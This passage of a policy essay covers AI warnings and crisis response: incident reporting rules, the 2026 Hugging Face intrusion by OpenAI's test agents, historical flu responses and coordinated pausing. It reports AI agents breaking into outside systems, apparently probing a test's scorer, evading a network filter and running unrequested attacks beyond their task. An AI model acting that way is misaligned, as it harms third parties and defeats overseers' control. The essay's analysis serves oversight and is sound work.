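The clearest improvement since then is in protection for employees who report dangers. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, so someone who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person each month what the company has done about the report. But these protections cover only employees whose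 job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer in another role who came across an alarming result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's rewritten act has no whistleblower section.

Coordination improved much less. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the decision, saying it was a reaction to a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards in limited circumstances. Access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls the episode a "pickup game" because officials and the company had no shared account of the facts and made up the rules as they went.

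A week before the takedown, a presidential memorandum gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies, partly to share intelligence about threats. Hersman thinks such partnerships are still too improvised and proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where officials and company staff with security clearances could examine classified evidence together. It would start with biological weapons. She points out that export-control law can make it a crime for a company to pass on findings that would help someone build a weapon, so the company's lawyers may advise it to stay silent.

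Her centre could not use companies' disclosures to punish them. This would encourage companies to report embarrassing results, but it could leave officials with evidence of recklessness that they couldn't use. A reasonable compromise would protect what a company promptly volunteers but let regulators act on the same facts if they obtain them another way.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from Fortune.

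| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |

The agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion, according to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The company that started the test did not realise that its agents had carried out the attack until a week after it ended.

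On 16 July an investigator would have had to consider at least four possible sources of the intrusion: a criminal gang, a foreign government, somebody misusing AI agents, or a test that had escaped. A huge number of rapid actions suggests automation, but all four could have used automated tools. Hugging Face held the records of the break-in and OpenAI held the records of the test, so someone needed to compare the two. A clearinghouse could have asked every frontier developer that day whether it had been running cyberattack tests. Asking would have taken little effort, and a prompt answer might have identified the source up to four days sooner.

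The agents' purpose took longer to establish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Stealing the answers would be a more obvious motive for a break-in during a test, but better protection for the answers would not stop an agent interested in the scorer. METR's conclusion is tentative, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour.

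METR also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, so a freak error by one agent is an unlikely explanation. But these are not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because the agents were exchanging messages and could influence one another.

The attack was a warning shot, yet OpenAI may not have had to report it in California. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so it could only have qualified as the fourth kind of incident. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, whether the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

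If the attack qualified and the reporting period began with OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, the company would have had until 4 August to report it to California. New York's rule, had it been in force, would have set a deadline of 23 July. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have ended on 25 July. None of these deadlines would have helped during the week before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have sent California a report, but it would have had to explain why an attack by an unknown intruder qualified as an AI incident.

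### How governments read the warnings

By September 2026, governments disagreed widely about what events like this showed. Axios reported that Trump rejected calls for AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. He also called the broader alarm a "hoax" and wrote before Xi Jinping's visit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. The Hugging Face attack can't have been a hoax, because OpenAI admitted it against its own interest. A sceptic could more reasonably argue that the attack did little harm and doesn't show that a catastrophe is near.

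On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). He may have signed because he had come to take the risk more seriously, or because he wanted to prevent binding rules. He gave up so little by signing that the accord is weak evidence for either explanation.

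Shortly before Xi's visit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched a declaration titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They wanted mandatory testing with outside review and wanted governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The signatories cited the Hugging Face attack, which the UN's scientific panel on AI had said exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards.

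The 22 leaders who signed relied on much of the same public evidence, so their signatures are not 22 independent confirmations of the danger. Their interests also differ from Washington's. The signatories The Tribune names include Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore. None of these countries is home to the companies that lead the field, so strict rules would cost their industries less than they would cost American industry. The leaders could still be right, and so could Trump, despite his interest in protecting American companies.

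Refusing to sign is also hard to interpret. The United States and China did not sign, and agreed on their own channel for AI incidents. India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign either, though the UK has one of the best-known government institutes for testing AI. A commentator in The Tribune thinks India wanted to keep its options open, which has little to do with how dangerous the models are. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but the commentator thought he was claiming the moral high ground while conceding nothing on China's capabilities.

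Governments could make such positions easier to judge by stating their assessment of the evidence separately from their policy views. A government might think there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic AI incident within two years and still oppose a UN agency because it expects the agency to be slow. Another might share that estimate and support the agency. If both published the estimate, outsiders could see that they disagreed only about the agency.

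### What an assessing body needs

A body that assesses AI warnings needs access to the model itself. Under SB 53, an incident report contains the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official who has only this report is like a Strategic Air Command officer who could see NORAD's display but not the sensor data behind it. New York's office can write rules that require more information after an incident, and the European Commission can demand access to the model. The Commission's power is the most useful, provided it has staff with the expertise to use that access.

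Finding those people will be difficult. California's office mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, while New York's department supervises banks and insurers. Kraprayoon and colleagues budgeted $400,000 for each employee of their clearinghouse, a rough indication of what it costs to compete with AI companies for staff. Hersman suggests borrowing experts from companies and keeping a reserve of vetted specialists for emergencies. The body should have enough permanent staff to build a harness and rerun a disputed test. It also needs a list of outside experts to call, since its permanent staff won't include specialists as narrow as an expert on Thai bees.

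Experts borrowed from AI companies bring a conflict of interest. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes in the Oman Observer that technical leaders from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to examine incidents and new capabilities. They would know more than almost anyone else there, but they would also be judging their own companies' models and those of competitors. The council could let them present evidence and answer questions, then leave the verdict to people with no stake in the companies. New York's office is a sensible model for funding because large developers must share its cost and can't withdraw the money if they dislike a finding.

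The assessors also need some independence from politicians. Officials may hesitate to confirm an alarm that their president has called a hoax, or to report that a test was faulty when their government has just signed a declaration about the danger. Fixed terms of office would help, as would a rule allowing ministers to reject an assessment but not rewrite it.

Easterly wants her council to ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for the signals is, and what to do if it were true. This is a good defence against missed alarms, but on its own it would encourage the mistake American officials made about yellow rain, when they kept adjusting the dangerous explanation to fit new evidence. Her council would also record the evidence against each scenario, but it should ask someone to make the best case for an innocent explanation as well.

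Requiring the body to publish dissent would make that work visible. California and New York keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Some secrecy is necessary because an attacker could learn from a detailed report how to repeat the incident. But the body can protect the details and still publish its conclusion, the number of assessors who disagreed, and which other findings would no longer hold if the dissenters were right. If the content of the dissent has to stay secret, the body should at least disclose that some assessors dissented.

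Finally, the assessors need a deadline. The deadlines in the two state laws and the EU code apply to companies. Both states require their offices to review the reports, but neither sets a deadline for reaching a judgement. Easterly's council would send a weekly assessment to one senior White House official, who would have to decide what to do next and could order more tests. That would make it much harder for a warning to go unread.

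A deadline can push assessors into claiming more than they know, as the CIA did about the Kara Sea. They should therefore be allowed to say they can't tell yet, as long as they name the missing evidence and the date of the next assessment. If a body had been required to give a first assessment within 72 hours of Hugging Face's disclosure, it could have written on 19 July that the intruder was unknown, that an escaped AI test was one possibility, and that it was waiting for developers to check their records. OpenAI found the answer in its own records the next day.

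## Acting on an unconfirmed warning and standing down

When an assessing body says it can't yet tell whether a warning is correct, officials have to decide what to do in the meantime. Health officials faced this decision in 1976 and 2009, when new influenza viruses appeared and nobody knew how far they would spread or how many people they would kill.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread rapidly among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Many had a common strain of influenza, but five soldiers, one of whom died, had a swine flu virus similar to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that three laboratories identified the virus independently. Blood tests later raised the number of known patients to 13 and suggested that about 230 recruits had caught it. None of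 the patients interviewed had been near pigs, so the virus was passing from person to person.

Laboratories had thoroughly confirmed the swine virus at Fort Dix, but officials still didn't know whether it would spread beyond the base. Early evidence suggested it might not. Two further searches at the base in February found only the common strain, and nobody ever isolated the swine virus anywhere else.

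David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), had to advise the government quickly. Drug companies grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply and would usually now slaughter their roosters, after which they could not start production again for several months. In March Sencer recommended making enough swine flu vaccine for the whole population and giving it to everyone, and President Gerald Ford agreed. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that one member of the government's vaccine advisory committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead.

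Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill, among people who had recently had the vaccine. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) reports that a nationwide search then found 1,098 patients, 532 of them recently vaccinated. It estimates just under one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, which implies that the programme caused roughly 400 cases.

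The next health secretary asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, what his department should learn from the swine flu programme. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) lists "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" among the programme's main features. Manufacturing the vaccine was urgent because producers had to keep their roosters to supply fertilised eggs, but nothing forced the government to decide in March whether to use it. In the chapter *Reflections*, they argue that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine at once and tied its use to a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

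They also wanted officials to write down their assumptions and say what evidence would change their minds. Officials had assumed that one dose per person would be enough and that the programme would need no new liability law. Both assumptions proved wrong within months, when a single dose didn't work in children and the manufacturers refused to release any vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. Without such a list, Ford had no clear reason to reconsider. His advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which would have been just as true in August as in March.

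One scientist on the advisory committee explained its logic to Neustadt and Fineberg with a table of four outcomes, based on whether a pandemic came and whether the government had a vaccination programme. He counted only a pandemic without a programme as harmful. Under the cost-loss rule, that sets the cost of acting at zero, so any possibility of a pandemic justifies vaccinating everyone. But he counted a programme without a pandemic as harmless, and people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome in that outcome.

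Sencer and Millar still defend the decision, though they call it "worthy of serious question and debate". They feared that if they waited for a second outbreak, the virus would outpace vaccination. Edwin Kilbourne, an influenza specialist who advised the government, also defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But leading sceptics in the state health departments told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months if swine flu had reappeared.

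The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much protection a delay would have lost. Suppose a pandemic would do $10 billion of damage, the vaccine costs $100 million to make and another $40 million to give, and vaccinating in advance would prevent 60 per cent of the damage. If stockpiling the vaccine until a second outbreak would still prevent 45 per cent, vaccinating in advance is cheaper on average only when the chance of a pandemic is above 2.6 per cent. If the states practised until they could prevent 55 per cent after a late start, that threshold would rise to 7.4 per cent, so they could wait for better evidence at less risk.

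### The 2009 pandemic

By 2009 countries had a shared rule for the first step, which is telling others. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that took effect in 2007, require governments to report certain diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO) in every case, including human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, a flow chart in Annex 2 of the treaty, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, asks four questions:

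1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment, according to *Risk assessment* by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. If fewer than two answers are yes, officials following the chart reassess when they have more information. The test works early because a country can answer yes to two questions before anyone knows the cause. A mistaken notification also does fairly little harm, because WHO's director-general decides separately whether to declare an international emergency and what to recommend.

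WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza on 11 June 2009. WHO's pandemic scale measured how widely a virus was spreading, so a mild disease could reach the top phase. Some governments had tied vaccine contracts to that phase, and the declaration committed them to buying millions of doses. Most cases turned out to be mild, although the virus killed many people, including young adults.

Critics accused WHO of removing severity from its pandemic guidelines in April 2009, shortly before it declared a pandemic. WHO denied this, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). Others suspected the drug industry of influencing WHO, because some experts who had helped write its earlier advice on antiviral drugs had also worked for the manufacturers. WHO at first kept its emergency committee members' names secret to protect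 them from pressure, which made the suspicion harder to answer.

Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the report on 1976, chaired the committee that reviewed WHO's handling of the H1N1 pandemic. The same outlet's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011) reported that the committee's preliminary findings cleared WHO of malfeasance. But the final report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), criticised the organisation for describing pandemics inconsistently and for weak procedures on conflicts of interest.

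In 2024 WHO's member states added a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*, to the regulations. A disease qualifies only if it meets, or is at high risk of meeting, each of three conditions: it is spreading widely, it is overwhelming health systems, and it is causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require a stronger joint response from governments. The new level, in force since September 2025, therefore depends on how much damage a disease does as well as where it has spread.

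The regulations also have a useful rule for standing down. WHO's temporary emergency recommendations expire after three months unless it renews them. A government that wants to keep a restriction in place has to look at the evidence again, and the restriction lapses if the government forgets about it.

Together, the two cases suggest that officials acting on an unconfirmed warning should take the cheap and urgent step first and make it easy to reverse. Each more expensive step should have its own trigger and expiry date. Someone should also be able to end the response without embarrassing a head of state, since Sencer and Millar concede that making vaccination a presidential initiative made it harder to stop.

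### If-then commitments

AI companies have adopted part of this approach in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. An *if-then commitment* names a dangerous capability and the measures the company must take if a model has it. For example, a company might promise to give only approved customers access to any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a rule specifies who must act and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

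They also note that companies' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a more basic objection in *Taking control* (2025), which is that these policies presume a model is safe until a test shows otherwise, whereas other high-risk industries have to show that a system is safe before they use it.

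A company that gives a model a *precautionary rating* treats it as if it had crossed a capability threshold until tests show that it hasn't. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched under the "High" cybersecurity rating. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the next level up. Such a rating is useful only if the company says what test result would rule out the danger. Otherwise nothing determines when the restriction should end, and a journalist may report that a model has reached a level when the company said only that it could not rule this out.

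### Pausing together

A company that stops work on a dangerous model achieves little if its rivals carry on building similar ones. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a procedure in five steps. Evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities. If it fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research. Other developers hear of the result and do the same. The first developer investigates and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes once the models meet a safety threshold. They describe four ways to organise this:

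| Version | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally, though the public and whistleblowers may apply pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett want a legal requirement eventually but think a shared auditor is the most promising version for now. A shared auditor would lower the antitrust risk, because competitors wouldn't have to discuss their plans with one another. They suggest the threshold for resuming might be stricter than the one for pausing. That would keep a model with borderline scores from being paused and resumed with every new test.

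They admit that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that a lagging company might want one so it could catch up. Honest tests could also cause trouble, because the more models developers test, the more likely it is that a harmless one will fail and stop the whole industry. The first failed test should therefore stop only the model that failed it. Other developers could check their own models while a second evaluator repeats the test, and pause if the second test confirms the result.

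### Preparing without a forecast

Both a pause and a stand-down require people who know how to carry them out. Mengesha and colleagues think governments should focus less on which AI crisis is most likely and more on which abilities they would need in many crises. Their example is pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. Britain planned for flu, but its plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

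The method starts with scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Raters then judge whether each government capability, such as restricting a deployed model, would help in each scenario, whether the government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what side effects it would have. A government can then choose its own rule for setting priorities, such as favouring measures that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or favouring protection against the worst cases.

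Of the 13 capabilities rated in a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The raters thought a government would usually have to prepare all but one of the capabilities in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would fail if it lacked any one of 12 capabilities.

These results are tentative because the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each no more than twice. The method also doesn't establish when to act. Its most practical suggestion is to choose the lead agency for each kind of crisis beforehand, which takes few resources and would be useful even if every alarm proved false.

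Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want countries to build the technical and legal means to halt advanced AI development everywhere. They expect the world to need a halt, but argue that even people who disagree should want the option. Having it may still tempt a government to act on weak evidence, so the conditions for using it matter as much as the means. Miotti suggests regular drills in which regulators measure how long it takes to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Drills should also include lifting the restriction, since Hawaii's emergency agency had left the equivalent step out of its checklist.

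### What the companies did in 2026

Between August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their own work several times. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India, all from 2026. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training by trial and reward.

| Date made public | Step | Apparent trigger | Condition for going ahead |
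|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that lacks stronger controls | It cannot rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating | Work must meet the controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and is holding back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack | None reported; the large run restarts on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks | Probably its models' break-ins at three real organisations during badly configured tests | None reported |
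| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Its assessment of Astra's cyber capabilities | Release from 3 September, with full cyber capabilities only for a small group |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent evades a network filter on 20 September and contacts an outside chatbot | OpenAI must be confident that it has additional safeguards |
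| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | None reported |

The trigger for the late September pause is uncertain. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, linked the pause to the agent that evaded the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. A company that announces a pause should name the event that caused it, because outsiders who don't know what the problem was can't judge whether it is fixed.

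Some of these steps were proportionate. On 7 August OpenAI didn't know whether Astra deserved the highest rating, Critical, so it restricted the riskiest work and kept testing. After it settled on Critical, it released the model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, because the rating required safeguards but allowed a restricted launch.

The companies made all of these decisions themselves, and the reported conditions for resuming depended largely on their own judgement. Outsiders could check some of the evidence. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Institute found that Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6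 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These results help to show whether the worry was justified, but not whether a paused training run has stopped.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the strongest evidence that OpenAI took its own warnings seriously, because the company gave up sales by doing so. A two-week pause in training costs less and is easier to fit around other work.

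### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic had promised to stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, but replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues describe the policy as making any slowdown depend on rivals taking verifiable measures.

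The case for the change is that a careful company may reduce the danger very little by stopping alone. Its rivals would keep going, and it would lose money and influence over how the industry develops. A promise that would do a company too much harm to keep is also a poor guide to what it will do in a crisis.

The case against it is that companies are most likely to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. Miotti had already objected to this kind of exception, which would let a company set aside its own rules if it thought a competitor was behaving dangerously. If every developer adopts the same condition, nobody pauses because each can wait for the others to do so first.

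The August suspension shows that Anthropic will interrupt some of its work without waiting for its rivals. But pausing a few training environments is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development of a model, so the suspension is weak evidence of whether the company would stop development on its own. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to letting them in. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If those evaluators can see training runs and report what they find, each company could check that the other had paused.

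### An invented 72-hour case

Suppose an AI company reports that its new model has completed, in two days and without help, a research project that would take five scientists three months. If the model really can do this, it might soon improve itself faster than anyone can test it. Officials put the chance that the claim is right at 40 per cent. They have three possible measures and estimate that each would prevent $1 billion of damage in the coming week if the danger is real:

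- keeping the model off the internet, which costs $3 million a week and is worthwhile above a 0.3 per cent chance of danger
- pausing the training of this model and similar ones at the same company, which costs $50 million a week and is worthwhile above 5 per cent
- pausing similar models at every company, which costs $500 million a week and is worthwhile above 50 per cent.

| Hour | News | Chance the claim is right | Action | Cost |
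|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company sees the result | 40% | It takes the model offline and saves the logs | $3 million a week |
| 6 | The government's lead agency receives the report | 40% | It pauses training at that company for up to seven days and asks rivals to check their own models | A further $50 million a week |
| 30 | A testing institute fails to repeat the result | 22% | Both measures stay in place while the institute finds out why | No new measure |
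| 66 | A better replication also fails | 3% | The institute sends its findings to the lead agency and the company | Staff time |
| 72 | The institute completes its review | 3% | The training pause ends, but the model stays offline for another week | $3 million a week |

The first failure to replicate the result is weak evidence against it, because the institute used its own software, which may not have suited the model. The institute had only a 60 per cent chance of repeating a genuine result and a 5 per cent chance of seeming to repeat a false one. By Bayes' rule, the failure lowers the estimated probability that the result is genuine from 40 to 22 per cent, still far above the 5 per cent needed to keep the pause. A successful replication would have raised the estimate to 89 per cent and justified the industry-wide pause.

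In its second attempt, the institute uses new tasks with the company's own harness, after checking that the method works on an older model with known abilities. This test would catch a genuine capability 90 per cent of the time, with the same 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If its errors are independent of the first test's, a second failure to reproduce the result lowers the estimate to 3 per cent. The institute also finds from the logs that a scientist had left a draft of the solution in a folder the model could read, which explains the original result.

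By hour 72 the false alarm has cost about $21 million. An industry-wide pause from hour 6 would have added almost $200 million. The government could announce at hour 6 that it was checking the claim.

The head of the testing institute should declare the stand-down. The company has too much to gain from an early end, so it may request one but not declare it. The official who ordered the pause may be reluctant to admit that it was unnecessary. The official could extend the pause for up to a week at a time, but only by publishing the reasons, and without an extension it lapses on the seventh day. The restriction on internet access should stay in place until the institute lifts it, because reconnecting a dangerous model by mistake would do more harm than keeping a safe one offline by mistake.

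A published expiry date would also have helped in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. From the first day, both sides would have known when the government had to justify the restriction again.
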